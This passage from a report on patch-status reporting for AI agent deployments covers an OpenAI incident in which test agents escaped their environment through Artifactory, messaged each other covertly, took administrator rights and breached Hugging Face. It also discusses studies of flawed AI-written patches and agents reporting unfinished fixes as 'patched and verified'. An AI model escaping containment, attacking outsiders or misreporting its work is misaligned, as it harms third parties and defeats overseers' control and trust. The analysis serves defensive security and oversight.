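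Agents also have faults unlike ordinary software flaws. A model may obey an instruction hidden in a customer's letter, and the vendor may respond by retraining the model or adding a filter. Either measure can make the attack succeed less often without stopping it, so there may be no fixed version to list in an advisory. Vendors may also classify such faults as model safety issues, which another team handles and which have no established system of public identifiers.

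A contract clause could require the vendor to notify the insurer whenever a flaw could have exposed the insurer's data, triggered an unauthorised action or damaged its logs, and to give the dates on which the flaw was present. This is narrower than requiring a CVE for every small correction to a hosted service, which would send security teams too many notices that require no action.

### OpenAI, JFrog and Hugging Face

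In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They got out through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and supplies them to other machines. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory for its research, which made it a self-hosted dependency of OpenAI's agent platform. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and JFrog's advisories.

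| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages through Artifactory, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, a second alert leads responders to the compromise. They take Artifactory offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
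| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog and starts a rebuilt copy of Artifactory |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a separate flaw in Artifactory |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluations |
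| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and finds that its own agents were probably the intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 27 July | JFrog releases Artifactory 7.161.15 and publishes the first 13 CVEs |
| 12 August | JFrog releases more fixes, including one for a flaw that agents had exploited on 9 July |

OpenAI describes the flaws behind the June compromise and the July escape as previously unknown. No patch existed for them, so a record showing every available patch installed would not have revealed the flaws, and having those patches would not have stopped the agents from getting out.

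Outsiders cannot fully check that account, because neither OpenAI nor JFrog appears to have published which version of Artifactory OpenAI was running. JFrog's description of CVE-2026-65616 matches the flaw of 26 June, and its advisory lists every version before 7.146.27 as affected. If they are the same flaw, OpenAI was running a version older than 7.146.27, but outsiders cannot tell how much older. The version's age matters because the flaw that gave agents internet access on 26 May may already have been fixed in a newer release. OpenAI does not describe that flaw as previously unknown, and some of the CVEs that JFrog published in July were for flaws it had fixed in much earlier releases.

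Patching did matter in one part of the incident, when agents used a publicly known Linux flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to take control of the machine running Artifactory on 19 July. OpenAI reports that this attack on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

It is unclear what "patched" means here. Summarising a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company patched the June flaw after the outage of 4 July. But according to the technical report, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths and removed a shared credential. Such mitigations can work well, but they leave the faulty code installed, so a patch record should list them separately from patches.

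JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) adds that OpenAI had a fully patched system within two days of the first security event, but doesn't identify that event. If it was the outage, the Artifactory system that agents escaped from again on 8 July was already fully patched. If it was the alert of 19 July, OpenAI had the fixes about a week before JFrog released them to other self-hosted customers.

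Customers who hosted Artifactory themselves had to plan and install an upgrade, while JFrog had already protected its cloud customers when it announced the fixes. The self-hosting customers' work also continued. JFrog's advisory page lists 43 CVEs for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August, compared with one in the nearly two years before.

The last of the 43, CVE-2026-82329, could give an outsider administrator rights under default settings. JFrog published it with a fix on 28 August. On 1 September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* that attacks had begun within days of disclosure. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre. An accurate patch record was very useful in this case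 because a fix existed and an operator could find out who still needed it.

JFrog has since made the details harder to see. It now puts new self-hosted releases behind a login, according to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. In its notes for two releases of 26 October, JFrog mentions several high-severity flaws but withholds their CVEs until later. Secrecy protects customers who have not yet upgraded, but a head of platform has to decide how urgent an upgrade is without knowing what it fixes.

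If JFrog received a similar report today, it would have to decide whether the 24-hour reporting deadline in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act applied, and it is unclear whether it would. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission, and its recitals exempt good-faith testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, but they also attacked a company that had not agreed to it.

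### Who owned the early warnings

OpenAI had warnings well before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June alert was easy to explain away because people running a hacking test expect hacking. The on-call staff correctly identified the source of the activity, but someone also needed to judge whether the agents were still within the limits of the test and have the authority to stop it if they were not.

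The restart on 7 July raises a similar problem. Responders had found an administrator-level compromise only two days earlier. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Under the insurer's matrix, security would have had to confirm that the cause was gone before the restart. The technical fixes of 5 and 6 July closed one route, but agents that could find new routes were also part of the cause.

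A clear owner might have kept the evaluations stopped, because one person would have received the observations from May, June and July together and would have had to justify carrying on. But with the same incomplete information, that person could have made the same choices. A short pause on 27 June also would not have removed the separate flaw that agents used on 8 July.

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts from its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

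The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes because it sets in advance what happens when nobody is sure. On 27 June, the default was to continue the run unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the plan mostly refers to teams rather than to one accountable person.

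### Two lawsuits over the agents' conduct

Two cases in San Francisco Superior Court now test whether OpenAI is legally liable for what its agents did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first on 29 September 2026. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents, but seeks no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*). Hugging Face is not a party. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the intrusion.

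The complaint relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), it alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The second allegation links the agents' conduct to human decisions, such as running the tests without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

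California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and accuses OpenAI of disregarding early warnings and deceiving the public about how safely it works. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests, though it had told the public of only 27.

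The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair-competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in penalties. The total could be much higher if the court counted the people misled instead. An order governing how OpenAI tests its agents could still cost the company more than the penalties.

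In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. This reply could weaken OpenAI's position on foreseeability, since a widely recognised danger is easier to foresee. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The June and July alerts, and the records of who saw them and what those people decided, are likely to be important evidence on this point.

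LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law does not make OpenAI automatically liable. It applies to companies that modify or use AI as well as those that develop it. If the insurer did business in California and its claims agent harmed a customer there, the insurer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone.

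## Why reported patch and version status is often wrong

The engineer who closed the insurer's ticket on 17 November with the note "patched to 4.2.2" wrote it in good faith, after successfully building a new image and moving the tag. Most false patch reports probably arise this way, when someone completes part of the job and the record shows all of it as done.

### From the advisory to the closed ticket

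Suppose that a week later the maintainers of an image-decoding package disclose a flaw that lets an attacker use a specially made photograph to take over the program that opens it. The insurer's agents use the package to open photographs of damaged cars. The security team sends the platform team a ticket with a three-day deadline.

The team first looks up which systems contain the package. This search misses any unregistered agents the insurer has not yet discovered. Because the team measures its progress against that incomplete list, the ticket can reach 100% while those agents remain vulnerable.

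Next the team needs to know which version to upgrade to. Projects often maintain several release lines and fix a flaw separately in each, so the first fixed release might be 3.4.2 on one line and 2.9.8 on another. An engineer on the older line upgrades from 2.9.5 to 2.9.7, the newest release in the company's internal package store, and correctly records an upgrade, but 2.9.7 still has the flaw.

The harness may not hold the only copy of the package. Programmers sometimes paste a library's source code into their own project or compile it into a single executable file, and the package manager then has no record of that copy. If the developers of the policy-lookup tool server did this in spring, upgrading the package won't change their program until they rebuild it with the new version. A scanner that reads only the package manager's records will miss the old copy.

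Caches cause another error. Docker, a common tool for building container images, saves time by reusing the results of earlier build steps. If the instruction for installing packages hasn't changed since October, Docker normally reuses October's result without checking the registry for newer versions, so the image has today's date but contains October's packages. Kubernetes also keeps copies of images. By default, it downloads an image with a tag such as `prod` only if the machine doesn't already have one with the same name and tag, so a restarted container can run old code on some machines and new code on others.

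Moving a floating tag such as `prod` can also undo a patch after someone has closed the ticket. If an engineer moves the tag back to last week's image because the new one garbles customers' names, the vulnerable package returns. Nobody thinks to reopen the ticket, since the rollback had nothing to do with security.

The old code can also keep running after the fix is in place, as it did on 17 November. On Linux, replacing a library's file does not change the copy that a running program has already loaded into memory. A query for the installed version returns the new number, so detecting the old code requires checking the running process.

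Version numbers can also make a patched system look vulnerable. Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat often backport security fixes, which means they copy a fix into the older release they support without changing its main version number. A scanner that compares only the main number raises a false alarm. These false alarms waste time and get staff used to dismissing the scanner's findings, so they may dismiss a correct one.

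Finally, patching a vulnerability does not remove an attacker who has already exploited it. Anyone who replaced the malicious LiteLLM releases in March still had to replace every key that the malware had read, and an ordinary patch ticket has no field for recording that step.

### What a 96% patch rate can hide

Some of these errors make a report about a known system false, and others leave a system out of the reports altogether.

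Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments of its agents, but its inventory lists only 850. The owners of the listed deployments report that 816 have the patch, so the dashboard shows 96% patched, but 5% of those 816 reports are wrong.

| Group | Deployments | Actually patched |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and reported patched | 816 | About 775 |
| Listed and reported unpatched | 34 | 0 |
| Not listed | 150 | Anywhere from 0 to 150 |
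| Total | 1,000 | About 775 to 925 |

The company can count on about 775 of its 1,000 deployments being patched. The true share is between 77.5% and 92.5%, depending on how many of the 150 unlisted deployments are patched, and that whole range is below the dashboard's figure. Between 75 and 225 deployments are vulnerable, but the platform team's list of remaining work has only 34 entries.

In general, if *c* is the share of deployments in the inventory, *r* the share of those reported patched and *e* the share of those reports that are wrong, the true patch rate is at least *c* × *r* × (1 − *e*) and at most that figure plus (1 − *c*). The width of this range depends only on *c*, so it narrows only if the company finds deployments missing from the inventory. If the company instead corrected every false report and patched those deployments, the range would rise to 81.6–96.6% but would still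 be 15 points wide.

The unlisted deployments probably have a lower patch rate than the listed ones, since nobody sends them patches, although some may update themselves. If half of the unlisted deployments had the patch, the true rate would be 85%.

The example is simpler than a real case. Some of the 34 deployments reported as unpatched may contain a backported fix, which would raise the true rate by up to 3.4 points. The 5% error rate would usually come from checking a sample. If the company checked 100 reports at random and found five wrong, the real error rate could plausibly be anything from about 2% to 11%, which would put the lower bound between 72% and 80%. A real company would also have to estimate its total number of deployments, which the example assumes is 1,000.

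### Emergency Directive 25-03

In autumn 2025, US federal agencies updated firewalls to the wrong version while attackers were exploiting the flaws the updates were meant to fix. The agencies reported their status much as owners of AI agents would.

Many governments and large companies use firewalls that run Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) software. Cisco's Firepower devices can run ASA or a related program, Firepower Threat Defense (FTD). SecurityWeek's *CISA Updates Guidance on Patching Cisco Devices Targeted in China-Linked Attacks* reports that two flaws in this software were discovered in May 2025, after attackers had exploited them against government organisations. CVE-2025-20333 lets attackers run code on the device, and CVE-2025-20362 lets them open restricted pages without logging in. Cisco released fixes on 25 September.

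CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 25-03*, the same day. It required civilian agencies to identify every ASA and Firepower device immediately. They had until the end of the following day to install Cisco's latest updates on devices that would stay in service, and 48 hours to install each later update. Before updating ASA hardware that faced the internet, they had to send CISA a copy of each device's memory so that analysts could look for signs of intruders. By 30 September, they had to remove devices that Cisco was about to stop supporting, with exceptions for critical missions. By 2 October, every agency had to file a complete inventory on CISA's template, including what it had done to each device.

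On 12 November CISA disclosed that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" after updating them to versions that were still vulnerable. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) refers to multiple organisations that believed they had applied the necessary updates but had not updated to the minimum version. CISA was tracking active exploitation of the vulnerable versions inside federal agencies, according to Help Net Security's *"Patched" but still exposed* (2025).

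This happened partly because the right version was hard to find. SecurityWeek reports that some agencies could not locate the latest software for their devices, and that CISA responded by publishing a list of minimum versions. According to Hackread's *CISA Urgent Warning*, for example, devices on the 9.12 line needed 9.12.4.72 and those on the 9.14 line needed 9.14.4.28, and these versions were often available only as special downloads. An administrator who took the newest version from the usual page could easily have ended up with one below the minimum.

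CISA found the errors by analysing the agencies' own data, so the agencies must have reported version numbers as well as a patch status. Otherwise, CISA would have had nothing to compare with the list of safe versions. The comparison would not catch an agency that entered a safe version for a device it had never updated. CISA's bulletin does not give the number of agencies or devices, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

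The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet for vulnerable systems, so its counts don't rely on anyone's report. It still detected around 48,000 unpatched appliances in early October and a little over 32,000 in mid-November. These figures cover all owners, mostly in the United States, so they can't be used to determine how many federal reports were wrong. They also exclude devices that can't be reached from the internet, which agencies also had to update.

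For cloud services, an agency could end up with a status that nobody had reported. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, advised agencies in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025) to assume that a provider was unaffected if it had not responded. Agencies following this advice would have treated a provider as unaffected even if its staff had missed the email.

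### A correct patch on a compromised device

In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, malware for Cisco firewalls that survives updates and ordinary reboots, which meant that some devices with the right version were still unsafe.

CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reports that attackers broke into a federal agency's Firepower device and installed an implant, Line Viper, which gave them access to its settings, passwords and encryption keys. Shortly afterwards they added a second implant, FIRESTARTER. The agency then applied Cisco's September patches, which closed the two flaws but left FIRESTARTER in place. In March 2026, nearly six months after the original breach, the attackers used FIRESTARTER to install Line Viper again.

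A record showing the device as patched would have been accurate throughout those months, but it would not have revealed the FIRESTARTER malware. CISA discovered the malware because its network monitoring picked up suspicious connections. FIRESTARTER persists by rewriting the list of programs the device starts at boot. Cisco (2026) locates it in the base operating system underneath the firewall software.

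The September directive had required memory copies only from internet-facing ASA hardware, and only the update for Firepower devices running FTD. The agency's device was a Firepower model running ASA software, which the directive lists separately from ASA hardware, so an agency could reasonably have concluded that the memory check did not apply. CISA's new directive closed this gap. The Record's *US agency breached through Cisco vulnerability, FIRESTARTER backdoor allowed access through March* (2026) explains that agencies that had finished the earlier updates were "still susceptible to persistence" and had until the next day to confirm they had checked for the malware. They also had to file a new inventory by 1 May.

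It was now unclear what counted as a complete repair. Cisco strongly recommended wiping and reinstalling compromised devices, and warned that unplugging a device would remove the implant but could corrupt the disk. FedRAMP (2026) nevertheless ordered cloud providers to unplug their devices by 29 April, while CISA advised organisations not to unplug theirs unless it told them to. An agency and its cloud provider could therefore both have reported "remediation complete" after taking quite different steps.

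An inventory entry of "7.0.9" also doesn't show whether a device on the 7.0 line of FTD has Cisco's fix, which consists of release 7.0.9 followed by a separate hotfix. Cisco changed its tables of fixed releases on 30 April and again on 19 May, so anyone who closes a ticket based on one of these tables should record which edition they used.

Cisco's test for the implant could miss it or flag a clean device. Cisco told administrators to look for a process called `lina_cs`, but the attackers could rename it, and a legitimate process of the same name sometimes got stuck and appeared in the results.

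FedRAMP also changed how it handled providers that did not reply. In April, it required every cloud provider to respond, even those that owned no affected device. The stated penalty for not responding was mild, a public notice that the provider was not following the programme's rules for its security inbox.

### Android phones and Equifax

False patch status is an older problem. An Android phone displays a patch level, a date showing how recent its security fixes are. In 2018, Security Research Labs (SRLabs) tested whether phones contained the fixes their dates implied. The researchers checked 1,200 handsets for every Android patch released in 2017, according to Tom's Guide's *Android Phone Makers Caught Fibbing About Security Patches*. Manufacturers do not usually publish their firmware's source code, so *Mind the Gap* (Lell and Nohl, 2018) presented a way to recognise patches in the compiled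 code.

Many manufacturers had left out patches. Karsten Nohl of SRLabs said that several had installed none and had moved the patch date forward by several months, which is hard to explain as an oversight.

SRLabs acknowledged in a June 2018 correction that its first results had overstated the problem (Schlabs, 2018, *The Android ecosystem contains a hidden patch gap*). Some tests assumed that manufacturers copied patches unchanged, so they classed modified patches as missing, much as a scanner misreads a backported fix. Some tests also had the wrong dates, and the averages included unofficial firmware built by volunteers. These mistakes were especially unfair to the manufacturers with the best records, because a few false findings weighed heavily in an average close to zero.

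The gap then shrank. Schlabs and Lell (2020), in *The Android patch ecosystem*, compared about 10,000 firmware builds that had 2018 patch levels with about 7,000 that had 2019 patch levels. The average number of missed patches in official builds fell from 0.7 to below 0.3. Most builds appeared within 38 days of the patch date, down from 44. Public exposure of the missed patches may have helped, but a comparison of two years can't separate its effect from other causes.

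Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had a different problem in 2017, when nobody was accountable for the patch status of the system that attackers broke into. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) announced the results of a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff. Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018), a blog post, quotes the main testimony from that investigation. On 7 March 2017, a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, became public. Two days later, Equifax's security team emailed an internal mailing list, asking application owners to patch within 48 hours. Equifax also scanned for vulnerable systems, but the scan missed an old portal for customer disputes because of the directory it ran in. No one patched the portal, and attackers got in through it weeks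 later.

The committee asked Graeme Payne, a former senior executive, who should have applied the patch. Payne did not believe that Equifax had designated an owner for the application or the system, and could only guess. So no particular person had to answer the security team's request, and a scan that should have caught the missing patch had come back clean. The company could not tell from that result whether the scan had checked the affected system.

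Surfing Complexity criticises the committee for hindsight bias and for apparently never interviewing the employees whom Payne named as probable owners. The complaint is fair, because without such interviews it is unclear whether those employees thought the portal was theirs. A 2015 audit had already found that Equifax was patching systems late. The company still relied on an honour system for patching and did not follow up the audit.

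### Deadlines and people who grade their own work

Regulators and security teams have good reason to demand patches within days, because language models can shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after its patch is published. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and work out how to exploit the flaw, as Anthropic explains in a study of how far models speed up such attacks. This used to take specialists weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

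But organisations usually judge whether a deadline has been met by the status of a ticket. Late on 26 September, an administrator at a federal agency may have updated a firewall without being sure that the new version was the right one. Reporting it as "patched" would meet the deadline, while "updated, version not confirmed" might not. Nothing in CISA's account suggests that agencies deliberately misreported, and confusion over versions is enough to explain what happened. Still, people check less carefully when they appear to have met a deadline and a check could only show that they haven't.

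The Android manufacturers had a stronger incentive to misreport. Customers could see the patch date but not the patches, so changing only the date took very little effort and brought most of the commercial benefit of patching.

Similar pressures arise inside a company when the team that installs a patch also reports on it. At the insurer, the platform team has a three-day target, and the head of platform's yearly review includes the share of tickets closed on time. An engineer who discovers that the containers never restarted has to reopen the ticket, which lowers that share. The insurer could reduce this pressure by adding a status between open and closed, "installed but not confirmed", which would stop the three-day count for the platform team. Security would then close the ticket after its own check. Not counting a reopened ticket against the person who reported the mistake would also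 help.

Punishing individuals can make records worse. Equifax dismissed Payne, ostensibly for not forwarding an alert that the security team had already sent to the mailing list. Payne replied that a senior vice president could not be expected to pass every alert down three or four layers of staff, and that a company relying on this had a problem. After such a dismissal, employees may forward more alerts, but the company still won't know who is responsible for restarting the server.

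### AI agents that write patches and report on them

Companies increasingly ask AI agents to write fixes, install upgrades or update tickets. An agent's patch may not work, and the agent may also report it as finished when it isn't. The first problem has much better evidence than the second.

In August 2026 the password-management company 1Password published *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, which tested AI-written patches for six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Linux, Chrome and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The researchers chose flaws whose fixes required changes in several places, and recent ones so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on each flaw in three environments with nine kinds of prompt, running each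 combination 20 times. Of the 6,480 attempts, they excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked for the existing official patch, which left 6,080.

*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that only 26.0% of the AI security patches fixed the flaw without side effects. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else in the program, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both. Overall, 49.3% of the patches left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

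Some prompts contained deliberate mistakes. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models were given only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, and fell to 15% when they were given wrong information. According to Underhill, the models often followed bad instructions even when the results of running the code contradicted them. This matters to the insurer because an engineer who misreads an advisory and passes the error on to an agent cannot rely on the agent to notice it.

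More than a third of the patches that stopped the attack were fragile. For example, both models often patched a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, by neutralising certain characters in the user's input. An attacker might find other characters that worked, so the correct fix was to replace the unsafe component that read the input.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports considerably better results. In February 2026, the Georgia Tech team tested ten combinations of harness and model on 63 software crashes from a US government competition. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63, or 71%, and the weakest about 36. A year earlier, Claude Code with an older model had fixed 33.

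The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Team Atlanta's agents got up to three attempts at each crash, and after a failed attempt they received the error messages from the build, the project's tests and a replay of the input that had caused the crash. The flaws in that study were synthetic and varied in difficulty, whereas 1Password picked six hard flaws and sometimes misled the models about them. In October 2026, 1Password added that it had received feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that 1Password did not test newer models with stronger security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Current models would very likely do better on both tests, so the 26% figure is a poor guide to their ability.

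Team Atlanta's researchers reviewed all 630 patches in their study by hand and found that 20% to 40% of those that had passed every automated check were wrong, depending on the combination tested. The most common fault was changing what the program normally did, followed by suppressing the crash without removing its cause. If a company lets an agent close tickets whenever the tests pass, and its software has similar flaws, at least one in five of those tickets will be closed with a wrong patch.

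There is little direct evidence on how often agents report unfinished work as done. 1Password and Team Atlanta judged the patches but not the messages that accompanied them, so their failure rates do not measure how often agents reported falsely. An agent might have warned that its fix was partial, or declared success on a patch that failed its tests. A company can measure false reporting on its own tickets by independently checking the work that agents report as done.

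Agents have no special way of knowing what the platform is running. Suppose the insurer asks an agent to upgrade the image-decoding package. The agent runs the installer, gets a message that version 3.4.2 is installed, and writes "patched and verified" in the ticket. But it has checked only the installed version, and the old process is still running. The engineer made the same mistake on 17 November, but an agent can make it faster and possibly on 14 systems at once. Asking the agent which model it runs on is no more reliable, because models can misidentify themselves.

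Researchers and vendors recommend checking patches separately from writing them. In feedback that 1Password published, Anthropic observed that companies can now generate patches faster than they can verify them. It advised running the patched code instead of just reading it, and keeping experts as final reviewers for now. Tim Jarrett of Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, told CyberScoop that some automated review is unavoidable and that a different tool from the one that wrote the patch should preferably do it. Team Atlanta had several agents patch the same flaw and asked another to pick the best candidate. This usually produced a better patch than relying on any single agent, and three candidates were enough to get most of the benefit.

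These studies concern writing new patches, but most of the insurer's patching is installing releases that other people wrote. An agent doing that task should look for the official patch, although 1Password had to disqualify attempts that did so. The failure rates apply more directly when the insurer fixes a private variant of its harness, or when the maintainers of one of its packages use an agent to write the release.

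### When a self-report is enough

One could object that this checking is excessive, because self-reports take almost no effort, most of them are true, and most unpatched flaws never lead to a breach. SRLabs itself noted that a few missing patches are usually not enough for a hacker to take over an Android phone remotely, because the hacker has to combine several flaws to get past the phone's other defences.

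The objection is right for many systems. Suppose that confirming a patch independently takes €15 of staff time and that 5% of reports are wrong. The insurer then spends €300 for every false report it finds. That is a waste of money for an agent that summarises the canteen menu and has no credentials, because a break-in would cost the insurer less. But the claims agent can pay out €500 at a time without approval, so a single false report about it could cost far more than €300.

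The calculation depends on two assumptions that are often wrong. The first is that the insurer knows which systems are low-risk. Equifax's dispute portal looked like a minor old application, but nothing on its network separated it from unrelated databases, and attackers used the portal to reach them. An agent that only summarises menus is low-risk until someone gives it access to the staff directory, and the person who rated it may never learn of the change.

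The second assumption is that errors are scattered at random, but they may cluster. When several agencies misunderstood which Cisco version was safe, each could have made the same error on every firewall it owned. In the company with 1,000 deployments, the 41 false reports might all come from the unit that priced health insurance, because its engineers had followed an outdated advisory. The average error rate of 5% would then understate the risk to that unit's customers.

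Self-reports can also become much more useful with almost no extra work. CISA caught its agencies' errors because they had supplied version numbers as well as the word "patched". The insurer could ask every owner for the digest of the image in use, the time of the last restart and the advisory edition they followed, all of which a script can collect in seconds. That would be enough for the canteen agent, but somebody other than the platform team should collect the evidence for the claims agent.

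## Component lists and signed build records

When the flaw in the image-decoding package became public, the insurer first had to find every system that contained the package. If the insurer keeps an SBOM for every image, its engineers can search those lists instead of logging in to each machine. A tool can write a new SBOM with each build, whereas the findings of a manual search would go out of date with the next build.

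### Making a list and matching it to known flaws

SBOM generators look for components in different places. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes some that read the metadata package managers leave behind, others that search compiled programs for identifying text, and others that inspect source code. Syft, a popular open-source generator, goes through the files in a container image and lists every package for which it finds an installation record or a lockfile entry. It can save the list in two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX.

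*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) requires six fields for every component: name, version, type, licence, SHA-256 digest and package URL. A package URL combines the registry, name and version in one string, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8` for one of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026. The list also shows which components depend on which others, so an engineer who finds LiteLLM there can see which package to upgrade or remove.

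A scanner then compares the list with public advisories. For the March attack, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) identifies the affected package as `pkg:pypi/litellm`. The scanner finds the entry with the same registry and name in the insurer's list and checks whether the listed version is affected.

This works only for flaws that someone has published. LiteLLM now distributes fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before it releases them publicly. Until then, a scanner that relies on public advisories will not flag the vulnerable version.

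### Whether a listed flaw can be exploited

A match shows that a vulnerable version is present, but an attacker may have no way to use the flaw. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components are not exploitable in that product. If this held for the insurer, about two of the 40 matches would be exploitable, but the platform team would have to investigate all 40 to find them.

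A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records the result of such an investigation in machine-readable form, so that others needn't repeat it. It names a product and a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement should also give a reason. Suppose the insurer has a letter-drafting agent that contains the image-decoding package only because another package depends on it. If it never opens images, the insurer can mark it "not affected" because the vulnerable code never runs. The claims agent opens photographs from strangers, so it stays "affected" until it runs the patched release.

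That reason isn't always valid for malicious packages. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. According to LiteLLM, the malware ran when a program imported the package, so a program that never imported it would have been safe. But according to the security company SOCRadar, LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained a `.pth` file, which Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM. For that version, a "not affected" statement would have been false if it relied on nothing having called the package.

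A correct VEX statement can also become false later, for example if the claims department lets the letter-writing agent read scanned documents. The statements are also self-reports, often by a vendor that saves itself work by choosing "not affected". Radanliev and colleagues try to base the status on evidence by recording which code runs during a job and which protections are active. But an attacker may still be able to trigger vulnerable code that didn't run during a recorded job by using a different input later. Their system uses its own four labels, which separate affected software with a mitigation from affected software that a person must review. The system doesn't block jobs based on VEX status.

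### When two scans disagree

Two tools can produce different component lists for the same software. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to differences in how the tools parse files and work out dependencies.

In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev and colleagues scanned one project's installed Python environment and found a vulnerability in version 2.7.1 of torch, a machine-learning library. They then made an SBOM of the project with Syft and scanned it with Grype, a vulnerability scanner, which found no vulnerabilities. The two methods had detected different sets of packages.

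Radanliev and colleagues recommend scanning the SBOM, because this removes false warnings, and then investigating the torch vulnerability separately. The insurer should be careful with this advice, because the SBOM scan missed that vulnerability, and a team that ran only that scan would not have known to investigate it.

Radanliev and colleagues measure the quality of a list by recording every module and library that a program loads and comparing this set with the SBOM. If *L* is the set of listed components and *T* the set the program loads, the capture rate is |*L* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|, and the share of listed components that the program never loads is |*L* \ *T*| / |*L*|. Suppose the claims agent loads 600 packages and its list has 590 entries, 570 of which it loads. The capture rate is 95%, and 3.4% of the entries are never loaded. Those 20 entries may cause false alarms, but the 30 missing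 packages are a bigger problem because no advisory will match them.

When Radanliev and colleagues switched off the part of their system that examines the environment before a job starts, the rate of missing components rose by 14%. Even this method can still miss components, because *T* contains only what the program loaded during the test. For example, a package that the claims agent needs only for a rare file format could be missing from both sets.

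The insurer could run two generators on each image and investigate every package that only one of them detects. This would not reveal code that both tools fail to detect, such as a library that a programmer pasted into another project.

### Lists for models, prompts and tools

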